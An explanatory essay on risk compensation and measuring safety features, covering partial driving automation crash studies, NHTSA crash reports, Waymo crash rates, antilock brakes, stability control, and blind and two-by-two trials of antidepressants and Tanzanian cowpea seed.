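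Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, looked for that hidden benefit in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024). The study used police-recorded crashes from 17 states and included only the kinds that the system might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle in front or drifted out of its lane. Mileage came from odometer readings. The table compares Rogues that had Nissan's partial automation with Rogues that had only the relevant crash-avoidance feature, which was emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane-departure prevention for lane-drift crashes. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets show the 95% confidence interval.

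| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

Cars with partial automation have about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but the difference is at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane-centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. Levitt and Porter made the same kind of check when they found an apparent protective effect of sobriety in frontal crashes.

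Headlights are one possible explanation for the difference in lane-departure crashes, which was largest in the dark. IIHS rated the basic Rogue's headlights poor, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have better ones. The owners may also have driven differently.

Mileage might also explain part of the pattern, because Cicchino could not separate motorway miles from other miles. Suppose owners with partial automation do 30% of their driving on motorways and other owners do 25%. Correcting for this would change the rear-end ratio from 0.74 to about 0.62 on motorways and from 0.57 to about 0.61 on other roads. The two ratios would then be almost identical, as one would expect if the system had no effect. Different shares would give different ratios.

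For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant difference in lane-departure crashes between cars with partial automation and cars with lane-departure prevention alone (ratio 0.89, interval 0.68 to 1.17). She did not compare rear-end crashes, because BMWs with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had a better emergency braking system, which worked over a wider range of speeds. Buyers of one feature often get others with it, so comparing adopters with non-adopters may attribute one feature's effect to another.

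The same caution applies to HLDI's newer study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, which IIHS describes in *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, property-damage claims were 13% lower with the most basic set of features and 39% lower with the fullest. The fuller sets typically contained newer versions of the technology, and people who pay for every option may drive differently from those who pay for none.

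Cicchino's results do not show that drivers offset a benefit, either. Partial automation may have no engineering effect beyond that of emergency braking, or it may have one that distracted drivers cancel. Drivers may also use it too little to affect crash rates. In one trial of Volvos, drivers used the system for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version, and individuals ranged from 0.2% to 65%. Among owners of cars with Super Cruise, 28% never used it. Only 6% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021 were of a type, and on a kind of road, that partial automation is designed for. If drivers used it for half of their miles on those roads, it could prevent at most 3% of all recorded crashes.

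### Attention over the first month

Researchers can avoid comparing buyers with non-buyers by lending people the car. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with Volvos fitted with Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an early study in which signs of inattention were more than twice as common by the end of the first month as at the start.

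Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, extended the work to 29 volunteers in three groups, each with a different version of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided on the same kind of road. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The researchers could not attribute the difference to the software, partly because they had begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on motorways, which reintroduced self-selection.

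Comparing each driver with themselves removes differences between people, but drivers still decide when to switch the system on. If they switch it on when traffic is light, they might have picked up their phones at those moments anyway. The increase over the month is harder to explain this way, unless the volunteers also changed where or when they drove.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports a separate study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. When the car detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, and if the driver did not react, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time,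 and around each reminder they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Counting only escalations would therefore have given the false impression that they were paying more attention.

These studies show that drivers change their behaviour, but not how many crashes the change causes. Cicchino also cites a study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than during manual driving in similar conditions. A driver may pay less attention while the car keeps a safer distance, and the net effect depends on both.

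### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, the American regulator NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes involving these systems, mainly so that it can find defects and order recalls. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on, or the driver tried to turn it on, at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. If the only consequence is that a vehicle needs towing, the company must report the crash for a self-driving car but not for a Level 2 car.

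The reports give the make and model, the month, the type of road and an account of what happened, though companies can ask NHTSA to keep the account confidential. Companies do not have to report how many cars they have sold with the system or how far those cars have travelled. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, warns that the counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. If one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20, but the first company's customers drove ten times as far, the first company has half as many reported crashes per mile.

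The counts depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash. With other cars, the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A company with better data collection will therefore seem to have more crashes. The order also leaves out crashes in which the system had been off for more than 30 seconds, so the file contains no comparison group.

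Comparing the crash rates of self-driving taxis and human drivers requires mileage data. Waymo publishes the distance its cars travel without a human driver, although no national rule requires it to. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used this in *Rise of the machines* to calculate that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The study included only three Waymo collisions with cyclists, and the interval for those ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to 269% more. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the data also contained 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise, another operator, but Cruise's mileage was not available, so nobody could calculate its crash rate.

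Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, separating driverless from supervised operation. They also note that robotaxis could increase total traffic, which would reduce or reverse the gain from safer cars. Total mileage would show whether this was happening.

For partial automation, a single mileage total would not be enough, because drivers choose when to use the system. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of American traffic but had only 10% of the crashes, so the crash rate per mile was about two-thirds lower there than on other roads. A useless system that people switched on only on interstates would therefore appear to prevent about two-thirds of crashes. Tesla has published crash rates with Autopilot on and off. In 2024, the researcher Goodall adjusted them for the amount of motorway driving, and the gap shrank. A fair comparison needs miles with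 the system on and off, on the same types of road and preferably by the same drivers.

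## Five kinds of study of antilock brakes

Researchers have made similar comparisons for antilock brakes. They lent the same drivers one car with the system and one without, and in Munich they randomly assigned taxi drivers to have it or not. Others tested the brakes on tracks, measured the speed of passing cars, or counted crashes in national records. The results range from a large benefit to none, mainly because each method measures something different.

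In an emergency, many drivers press the brake too hard and lock the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An antilock system senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal firmly, and can steer while braking.

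### On the test track

Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel antilock brakes (ABS) at its Ohio track, switching the system on and off. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarises the results; LTVs are light trucks and vans. No vehicle slewed in 494 straight-line emergency stops with the system on. With it off, vehicles slewed in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant, 11 times by more than 45 degrees. The system also shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels push up a pile of stones that helps slow the car.

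These tests measured what the brakes can do for an expert who knows to press the pedal hard. No vehicle was already sliding when the driver began to brake. The testers also decided how fast to go, so the results don't show how fast an ordinary owner would choose to drive.

Predicting the effect on crashes requires applying such results to real roads. *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) cites a 1986 German estimate that fitting antilock brakes to every car in Germany could cut crashes involving injury or heavy damage by 10% to 15%. According to Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, that estimate came from past crashes of cars without the system. It therefore covers only the engineering effect, like the simulations of automatic emergency braking.

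### Taxis in Munich

In the Munich trial, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes and recorded their crashes from 1981 to 1983. They were testing the prediction, from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run.

The trial found no overall difference in crash rates between the two groups, but the groups had different types of crash. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so Evans interprets the trial as evidence of a net reduction in harm. The value of f therefore depends on whether the researcher counts crashes or harm. If the brakes should have prevented 10% of crashes and the number did not fall, f is −1. If the researcher counts injuries or damage instead, f is above −1 because the average crash was milder, which is a problem for Wilde's theory.

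The finding of no difference is also imprecise. Evans later calculated that if antilock brakes helped only on wet roads, they would cut total crashes by about 2%, a change too small for the Munich trial to have detected.

Drivers were assigned to cars at random, so the brakes must have changed the mix of crashes, unless the groups happened to differ. The trial does not show how. The researchers collected data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes only in 1985 and 1986, after the crash records ended. They identified six ways in which drivers could lose some of the safety gain, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. Either of these might explain the earlier crashes, but nobody measured them at the time.

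### Speeds at the roadside

Watching ordinary traffic avoids this delay. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) matched video recordings of 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport with questionnaires the drivers answered on arrival. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front at a significantly shorter interval than taxis without them. They went no faster, but the traffic may have been too dense for drivers to choose their speed. The shorter gaps fit Elvik's expectation that drivers would respond more to antilock brakes than to air bags. Drivers of taxis with antilock brakes also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, though differences between the drivers or their cars might account for that.

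*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a licence-plate study in which NHTSA put a laser speed gun and a video camera on bridges over four divided highways in Ohio, each with a 65 mph limit. The equipment recorded cars as they drove away, so that drivers would not notice it in time to slow down. Researchers read the plates from the video, got each car's identification number from the state and used it to find out which brakes the car had.

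The final data covered 7,464 vehicles. Those with antilock brakes averaged 69.9 mph and the others 69.5 mph. Vehicles with antilock brakes were slightly faster at all four sites and on both wet and dry roads, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the site, the road surface and the age of the car. The adjustment matters because antilock brakes were more common on newer cars, and the newest cars went about 1 mph faster than the rest. Without the adjustment, a gap of 0.4 mph between groups of this size would be more than three standard errors from zero.

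Mazzae and colleagues also compared the brake types among only those cars travelling at or above a given speed, and write that they found no significant effect at any speed. But their table gives p-values below 0.02 for cars doing at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 mph, and their threshold for significance was 0.05. The table does not give the size or direction of these differences.

Even a 0.4 mph increase could be important. A common rule of thumb is that the risk of a fatal crash rises with the fourth power of speed. By that rule, driving 0.6% faster raises the risk by about 2%. A few drivers may also have sped up by much more than the average. If one driver in ten went 4 mph faster because of the brakes and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.4 mph.

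Evans had tried to find a speed difference in other ways. He asked a few hundred acquaintances and people at his talks whether antilock brakes had changed their driving. Many said they sometimes drove faster because of them, and nobody was confident of ever having driven slower. Evans, who worked for General Motors, also looked at the traffic convictions of Oregon drivers who owned one of seven of the company's models. Owners of the versions with antilock brakes had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to their other convictions, than owners of the versions without. But the cars with antilock brakes were all a year newer, and Evans did not have the data to correct for that. He treated the result only as a reason for a better study.

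### A month with the brakes and a month without

NHTSA's next study had far fewer participants but recorded far more about each one. In Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, 12 commuters each drove a borrowed Chrysler for two months. The antilock brakes worked for one month. For the other, the researchers removed a fuse to disable the system and hid every sign of it. They gave each driver a list of the car's features, including the type of brakes, but did not say that the study was about brakes. Half of the drivers had the working antilock brakes first.

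Sensors and cameras recorded speed, acceleration, steering, lane changes and the gap to the car ahead. None of these differed significantly between the two months. On the stretches of road the researchers compared, drivers averaged 66.5 mph with either type of brake. They spent 37% of their miles at least 5 mph over the limit with antilock brakes and 42% without. The average gap to the car ahead was 1.52 seconds with antilock brakes and 1.39 seconds without, the opposite of the Oslo result. However, the sensor that measured the gap had failed in half of the cars, and the data on how hard drivers pressed the pedal were also unusable.

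The study did find that drivers aged 18 to 25 went 3 to 5 mph faster than those aged 40 to 60. The researchers took this as evidence that their method could detect a response to the brakes. However, a method that can detect a difference of 3 mph may miss one of 0.4 mph.

In a month of commuting, the drivers also had little chance to learn what the brakes could do. The system came on only 17 times in the study, and in only one of those cases was the driver trying to avoid a collision. Evans suggests that people adapt through experience. A driver who brakes hard on snow and stays in control may approach the next snowy road a little faster, while someone whose car skids will slow down.

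From these two studies and its other research, NHTSA concluded that changes in driving could not explain the disappointing crash figures. Part of its argument came from a telephone survey in which 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had antilock brakes. The agency asked how people could adapt to something many of them knew so little about. But 82% did know, and the agency's own account of adaptation allows for drivers responding to the feel of a car without knowing what equipment it has.

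Both studies also left out many of the drivers and roads where a response would matter most. The Ohio researchers filmed only in daylight, usually when it was not raining, and never on two-lane country roads, which they considered too dangerous for their staff. The instrumented-car study excluded anyone with a drink-driving conviction or more than one crash in five years. In the Ohio study, Mazzae and colleagues acknowledge that drunk drivers or habitual risk-takers might respond even if average drivers do not. Drivers can also respond in ways other than changing their speed, as the shorter gaps in Oslo show.

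In a 1991 test-track experiment for Transport Canada, Smiley and Rochford told 40 people about the benefits of antilock brakes and let half of them practise emergency stops. Those who had practised then drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, while those who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster. People may take risks on a closed course that they would avoid in traffic, so the experiment shows that drivers can adapt but not how often they do so in traffic.

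### Crashes that brakes cannot affect

Crash records include the drivers and roads that the cameras missed, but they do not say how far each car travelled. Researchers get round this by using a control group of crashes that the brakes could hardly have influenced, such as those in which a car was standing still when someone hit it. Cars that cover more miles have more of these crashes too, so the number of control crashes can stand in for exposure. The calculation is

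change in risk = (affected crashes / control crashes, with the feature) / (affected crashes / control crashes, without it) − 1

An early NHTSA analysis from 1994 used this method on fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. For each car, it compared the last two model years without antilock brakes with the first two that had them. The control group was collisions between vehicles on dry roads, because the brakes seemed to make little difference to those.

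| Cars in fatal crashes | Without antilock brakes | With antilock brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles, dry road (control) | 1,021 | 858 |
| Collisions between vehicles, wet road | 246 | 158 |
| Ran off the road (rollovers and fixed objects) | 431 | 463 |

The ratio of wet-road crashes to control crashes fell 24%, from 0.241 to 0.184. The ratio for cars that ran off the road rose 28%, from 0.422 to 0.540. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains also fell, by 27%. The decreases and the increase nearly cancelled out, so the brakes made almost no difference to fatal crashes overall.

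The method needs a correction if newer cars have a different mix of crashes for reasons other than antilock brakes. In Texas, Evans found that the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26% lower for 1992 General Motors cars with antilock brakes than for the 1991 versions without them. But the ratio was also 10% lower for other 1992 models than for other 1991 models. After correcting for this (0.741 / 0.902), the reduction was 18% in Texas and 10% across five states.

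Kahane and Dang analysed 38,251 cars in fatal crashes between 1995 and 2007, ten times as many cases as the 1994 analysis. They chose 60 models in which the share of cars with antilock brakes had changed sharply from one model year to another. Their control group contained cars that were stopped or moving slowly, cars hit from behind, and cars whose drivers were not at fault in a collision on a dry road.

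Many of these models gained air bags at about the same time, which lowered the number of fatal frontal crashes. Kahane and Dang therefore gave extra weight to deaths in cars with air bags. For example, they counted a crash that killed only a belted driver in a direct frontal impact as 1.33 crashes, because air bags prevent about a quarter of such deaths. This adjustment lowered the estimated reduction in the affected fatal crashes from 2.7% to 0.9%, or 1.1% when scaled to a change from no cars having antilock brakes to all cars having them.

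The table shows how crash rates changed with four-wheel antilock brakes. Negative numbers mean fewer crashes.

| Type of crash | Cars, fatal | Cars, all crashes | Light trucks and vans, fatal | Light trucks and vans, all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% | +1% | −8% |
| Ran off the road | +9% | +1% | +6% | −11% |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% | −17% | +1% | −20% |
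| Hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% | −14% | +42% |

Neither overall figure for fatal crashes is statistically significant. For cars, the 90% range runs from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase. The reductions of 6% and 8% in all police-reported crashes, most of which are not fatal, are significant, and crashes with nonfatal injuries fell by about as much. On wet, snowy or icy roads, cars with antilock brakes had 37% fewer at-fault collisions with other vehicles. This undermines the inference from the instrumented-car study that a system that comes on so rarely is unlikely to prevent crashes. Crashes are also rare, so a system that seldom comes on can still prevent some of them.

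If the German prediction of 10% to 15% is a fair estimate of the engineering effect, a 6% fall in injury crashes puts f between −0.6 and −0.4, and a 1% fall in fatal crashes puts it at about −0.9. But the prediction was for another country and based on cars from before 1986, and it may have been too high.

Antilock brakes may also have made some crashes in Kahane and Dang's control group more common, namely those in which the car was hit from behind. Evans found that, on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stop faster than the following driver expects. The 30% estimate uses side impacts to measure exposure and has a standard error of 14 points. Suppose that these collisions make up a tenth of the control crashes and rise by 30%. The control count would then be 3% too high, and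 a true increase of 2% in the affected crashes would look like a fall of 1%.

Using control crashes also hides any extra trips that drivers make because they have antilock brakes. Some drivers told Evans that they would not have made a particular trip without them. Extra trips in bad weather add to both the control crashes and the others, so the ratio hardly changes even though more people are on dangerous roads.

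### Why more cars ran off the road

Despite these faults, the net effect of antilock brakes is fairly well known, but nobody has established why it is so small, and in particular why the brakes led to more fatal crashes in which cars left the road. Kahane and Dang describe the cause as unknown.

Differences between buyers are the least likely explanation, though they can mislead a simple comparison. Among the roughly 21,000 car owners who answered Broughton and Baughan's postal survey in Britain, drivers with antilock brakes reported about 10% fewer accidents than those without. The drivers with antilock brakes were also more likely to be middle-aged men, drove further and had bigger engines. After adjustment for such differences, the reduction was 3% and could have been due to chance. Winston and colleagues likewise found no significant effect among drivers in Washington State. But the American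 crash studies compared the same models a few years apart, mostly before and after the brakes became standard. The same pattern appeared in models that later dropped the brakes as standard, where the newer cars were less likely to have them. Sportier designs or different buyers arriving with each new model cannot easily explain that.

Drivers may also have used the brakes wrongly. When the system activates, the pedal vibrates and makes a noise, which can startle people into letting go. Others pump the pedal, as they learned to do with ordinary brakes. In 1995 NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers began a campaign with the slogan "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% before the campaign and 9% in the later data, which fits the idea that drivers had to learn to use the brakes. Newer and older cars had similar increases in the later data, so better equipment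 probably did not cause the change.

The British survey partly supports this explanation. Men aged up to 55 who knew something about antilock brakes reported fewer accidents than men of the same age without the system, while those who knew nothing about them reported about the same number. Overall, men in this age group had 16% fewer accidents with the brakes. Women had 18% more, which just missed statistical significance, and even well-informed older men had somewhat more. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The results also depend on which drivers replied, since only about a quarter of those who received the survey did, and it could not include drivers who had died in crashes.

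Drivers might also steer too sharply. If someone brakes in panic and turns sharply, the car will slide straight ahead if the front wheels lock, and may hit the car in front. With antilock brakes, the car still turns and can leave the road. To test this, NHTSA researchers pushed a polystyrene car into the path of volunteers on a test track. Some steered excessively, but few ran off the road as a result. On the dry track, 69% of the volunteers did not brake hard enough to activate the antilock system or lock the wheels.

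Even so, one pattern in the crash records fits a steering problem. Fatal crashes in which a car hit a fixed object side-on rose by 30% with antilock brakes, and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads. A car that hits a tree sideways was probably already turning out of control. Kahane and Dang suggest that hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a spin, which antilock brakes alone usually cannot stop. If so, these crashes could have increased without drivers becoming less careful.

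Risk compensation remains possible too. Evans found that rollovers were 39% more common with antilock brakes, relative to other crashes, and argued that rollover risk is so sensitive to speed that a tiny increase in speed could cause a large rise. Faster driving could also lead to fewer collisions with other vehicles but more cars running off the road, if the brakes help a lot when a driver has to stop in a queue and very little when a driver enters a bend too fast. The main difficulty with this explanation is that the increase fell from 28% to 9%, when it should have grown if owners had been learning to trust the brakes.

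Drinking may connect several of these explanations. Kahane and Dang describe a study by Harless and Hoffer, who found that almost all of the early increase in run-off-road crashes was among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with antilock brakes had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998 the excess had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer thought that drinking drivers were slow to learn how to use the brakes. Alternatively, drinking drivers may have been the most inclined to drive faster. Neither of NHTSA's studies of ordinary driving could examine this group.

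Which explanation is right matters in practice, because teaching people about the brakes could help with one problem and worsen another. A driver who knows to keep pressing the pedal will stop sooner, but in the Canadian experiment the drivers who had learned and practised this drove faster.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control, the next major change to brakes, had a much larger effect. It uses the same hardware as antilock brakes, but it also compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is moving. If the car starts to spin or slide, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power, even if the driver has not touched the brake.

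*Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (Sivinski, 2011) compared models from just before and just after stability control became standard, again using control crashes to stand in for exposure. Cars with stability control were 23% less likely to be in a fatal crash, and light trucks and vans were 20% less likely. In cars, fatal impacts with fixed objects fell by 47% and fatal rollovers by 56%, so stability control was most effective against the types of crash that had increased with antilock brakes.

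One reason for the difference may be that drivers seldom notice stability control. Sivinski notes that they are often unaware it has acted, and Hedlund's first condition for risk compensation is that people notice the change. But stability control also needs no skill with the pedal, and it corrects spins, which antilock brakes do not. The same difference would therefore appear whether the problem with antilock brakes was overconfidence, misuse of the pedal or too much steering.

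The 23% is a net effect, so it does not prove that drivers did not respond. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals were 9% more common in vehicles with stability control. The increase could be due to chance, but it had also appeared in NHTSA's 2007 analysis, which used some of the same data. The agency planned to check it again once it had more data.

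## Trials that vary what users believe

In most of the brake studies, researchers controlled which cars had the new brakes but not what drivers believed about them. Medical researchers routinely control belief as well. In a double-blind trial, they randomly assign each patient to the drug or an inert placebo, and neither the patients nor the staff treating them know who got which. Both groups have the same reason to feel protected, so any difference in harm between them comes from the drug itself.

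A blind trial therefore measures the engineering effect well but does not measure the behavioural response. In the earlier example, a feature cuts injuries by 40% and people who trust it take 30% more risk. In a blind trial, both groups are equally unsure whether they have the feature and take equal risks, so the treated group has 40% fewer injuries whatever that level of risk is. In an open trial, people know whether they have the feature, so only the protected group takes more risk. It has 22% fewer injuries, which is the net effect of the protection and the change in behaviour. Researchers who run both trials can calculate f.

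*Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* (Veerus, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) describes such a pair of trials in Estonia. The researchers randomly assigned 4,170 women to a blind or an open trial of hormone therapy, and told them which it was before they decided whether to take part. The open trial was joined by 1,001 women and the blind one by 777. If women who dislike uncertainty stayed out of the blind trial, self-selection made the two groups no longer comparable, despite the randomisation.

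### Randomising the odds

A single trial can replace both if researchers also vary how likely people think it is that they are protected. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, call this a two-by-two blind trial. Researchers randomly give each person a high or low chance of treatment and tell them the odds. They then assign people to the treatment or a placebo at those odds, without telling anyone the result. People told they have a 75% chance should behave more like protected people than those told 25%, and the two groups are chosen at random.

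The invented figures below are injuries per thousand people.

| | Placebo | Real feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low stated chance | 10 | 6 |
| High stated chance | 13 | 7.8 |

With low odds, the feature prevents 4 injuries in 10, which is the 40% engineering effect. The placebo column shows the effect of belief alone. Nobody in it has any protection, yet the people with high odds have 30% more injuries because they take more risk. The net effect is a 22% reduction, from 10 injuries among people who rightly think they are unprotected to 7.8 among people who rightly think they are protected.

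Chassang and colleagues also calculate an interaction, which is the difference between the number of injuries the feature prevents in each of the two rows. Here it is 5.2 − 4 = 1.2 injuries per thousand. The feature prevents 40% of injuries in both rows, so the interaction doesn't mean that it works better for people who take risks. It prevents more injuries among them because riskier behaviour leads to more injuries.

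The interaction is more revealing when the percentage of injuries prevented changes. If the bottom-right figure were 10.4, the feature would prevent only 20% of injuries among people who took more risk, as a helmet designed for slow falls might. The feature would then backfire overall (10.4 against 10), though an ordinary blind trial at low odds would still show 40% protection.

These calculations treat people told they have a low chance of protection as if they were sure they had none, and people told they have a high chance as if they were sure they were protected. A blind trial can't use odds of 0% or 100%. If risk-taking rises in proportion to the stated chance, a trial at 25% and 75% would measure a 14% increase in risk instead of 30%, and would put the net effect at 32% instead of 22%. More extreme odds would reduce this error, but at 95% only one person in twenty gets the placebo,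 which leaves very few people in whom to measure the effect of belief alone.

### Antidepressants at different odds

Nobody had run a two-by-two trial when the 2015 paper appeared. Chassang and colleagues approximated one by combining six existing placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants, three of paroxetine and three of imipramine, an older drug. Patients had an even chance of getting the drug in three of the trials and a 65% to 70% chance in the others. American rules require researchers to tell participants these odds.

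Patients did respond to their odds of getting the drug, at least in deciding whether to stay in the trial. About a quarter dropped out of the trials with even odds, and the dropout rate was 15 to 20 percentage points lower in the others. Patients on the drug were no more likely to stay than patients on the placebo, so the drug's effects do not explain the difference.

The table shows the estimated improvement in points on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 40.

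| | Paroxetine | Imipramine |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, at even odds | −1.3 | 2.9 |
| Higher odds, on placebo | −1.0 | 5.1 |
| Interaction | 3.4 | −0.9 |

Imipramine helped, and so did higher odds of getting it, but neither increased the other's effect. For paroxetine, only the interaction between the drug and the odds is statistically significant. The drug had no detectable effect at even odds, but it was about 2 points better than the placebo at higher odds (3.4 − 1.3). Chassang and colleagues conclude that patients who were more confident of getting paroxetine changed their behaviour in some way that made it work better, but they do not know what the patients did differently.

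This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because patients were not randomly assigned to trials. Only one of the paroxetine trials had even odds, and its patients had minor depression, while those in the other two had major depression. Anything unusual about that trial would look like an interaction. The estimate fell only slightly, to about 3, when they adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but they could not adjust for everything else that differed between the trials.

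Confidence apparently helped these patients. Confidence in a safety feature could instead make it less effective, and Chassang and colleagues warn that an ordinary blind trial could then hide harm.

### Letting people choose their odds

The design grew out of an earlier paper. Chassang, Padro i Miquel and Snowberg (2010), in *Selective Trials*, treat unobserved effort as the central problem of trial design. Their example is a product for purifying drinking water. Researchers can check whether a family has treated the water at home, but not what its members drink elsewhere, and people will take trouble over the product only if they expect it to be worth the trouble. In the simplest version the product does nothing without effort, so an ordinary open trial measures

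measured effect = true return × share of people who make the effort

If the trial finds 6 percentage points less illness, the product might reduce illness by 20 points among the 30% who use it properly, or by 6 points among everybody. An information campaign would help only in the first case.

They propose letting people influence their own chance of treatment. Each person names the highest price they would pay for the product, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone who named at least that much buys the product at the drawn price, and everyone else joins the control group. People have no reason to lie, because the price they name affects whether they buy but not what they pay. Among people who named the same price, some get the product and some do not. In the simplest version, anyone willing to pay intends to use the product properly, so comparing those who got it with those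 who did not gives the true return.

This approach fails if the product also gives some protection to careless users, because a person may pay for it and still use it carelessly. In that case researchers can run a blind version in which they tell participants their chance of getting the real product, and vary that chance. People with a very low chance won't make an effort, so any difference in their outcomes between the product and the placebo is the protection that comes without effort.

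If there is no convincing placebo, researchers can tell people whether they have the product and vary a payment that depends on the outcome. Someone who is fully compensated for falling ill has no reason to put effort into using the product, so comparing such people with and without it also measures the protection it gives without that effort. This design suits minor harms, because no payment can compensate a driver for dying.

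In a selective trial, keener people are more likely to get the product, so the two groups are less evenly matched in size at each level of keenness, and a small trial loses precision. The price people name can also be a bad measure of keenness if poor people name low prices because they have little money. The paper suggests that researchers could instead measure keenness by asking people to wait or to sit through several information sessions.

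### Seeds in Tanzania

Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, ran open and blind trials side by side with cowpea farmers in Tanzania. They randomly assigned 583 households to four groups. Two groups knew whether they had modern or traditional seed. The other two received their seed in closed paper bags, and the staff who handed out the bags did not know which type was inside. The modern seed came with a purple protective powder, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed with it too. In the blind trial, 96% of farmers said they could not tell which type they had.

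| Average harvest (kg) | Modern seed | Traditional seed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers knew the type | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Farmers did not know | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In the open trial, farmers with modern seed harvested 36% more. In the blind trial, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Bulte and colleagues conclude that effort accounted for the whole effect in the open trial. Farmers planted seed they knew was traditional on smaller plots, and chose better soil for seed they knew was modern. But adjusting for plot size, soil, labour and the use of fertiliser or pesticide hardly shrank the gap between informed and uninformed growers of traditional seed, so most of the response was in things the researchers had not measured.

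The main weakness is that 260 of the 583 households had no harvest measurement. Some had not planted the seed, some had planted it and harvested nothing, and the researchers could not reach others. In the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, the economist Berk Özler, working from an early draft, argued that farmers who are unsure about the seed may be less likely to plant it, so not planting is part of the response. When Özler counted the missing harvests as zero, the two groups with traditional seed averaged 3.52 kg and 3.51 kg.

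The published data support a milder version of this criticism. Leaving out households that the researchers could not reach, and counting those that did not plant or harvest as zero, gives average harvests in the open trial of about 6.3 kg for the modern seed and 4.5 kg for the other. In the blind trial the averages are 6.2 kg and 5.3 kg. The modern seed's advantage is therefore 0.9 kg when farmers don't know which seed they have, half the 1.8 kg in the open trial. With so few farmers, neither the 0.9 kg nor the difference between the two trials is statistically significant. Effort probably mattered, but the claim that it explains the modern seed's whole advantage depends on ignoring farmers who harvested nothing.

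Özler also suspected that the purple powder led blinded farmers to assume they had the modern seed, which would explain why they worked as hard as farmers who knew they had it. If so, the blind trial still compared the seeds fairly, but its farmers were not behaving like people who thought they had an even chance of having the modern seed.

The Center for Global Development's *Should Development RCTs Be Blind?* (2014) makes a different objection. A government that hands out seed will tell farmers what it is, so an open trial measures the effect the government needs to know. That is right for the first harvest, but 58% of the farmers who received modern seed said the harvest was no better than the previous year's. Bulte and colleagues expect disappointed farmers to put in less effort the next time. Any part of the effect that comes from belief can fade as people learn, while the part that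 comes from the seed should last.

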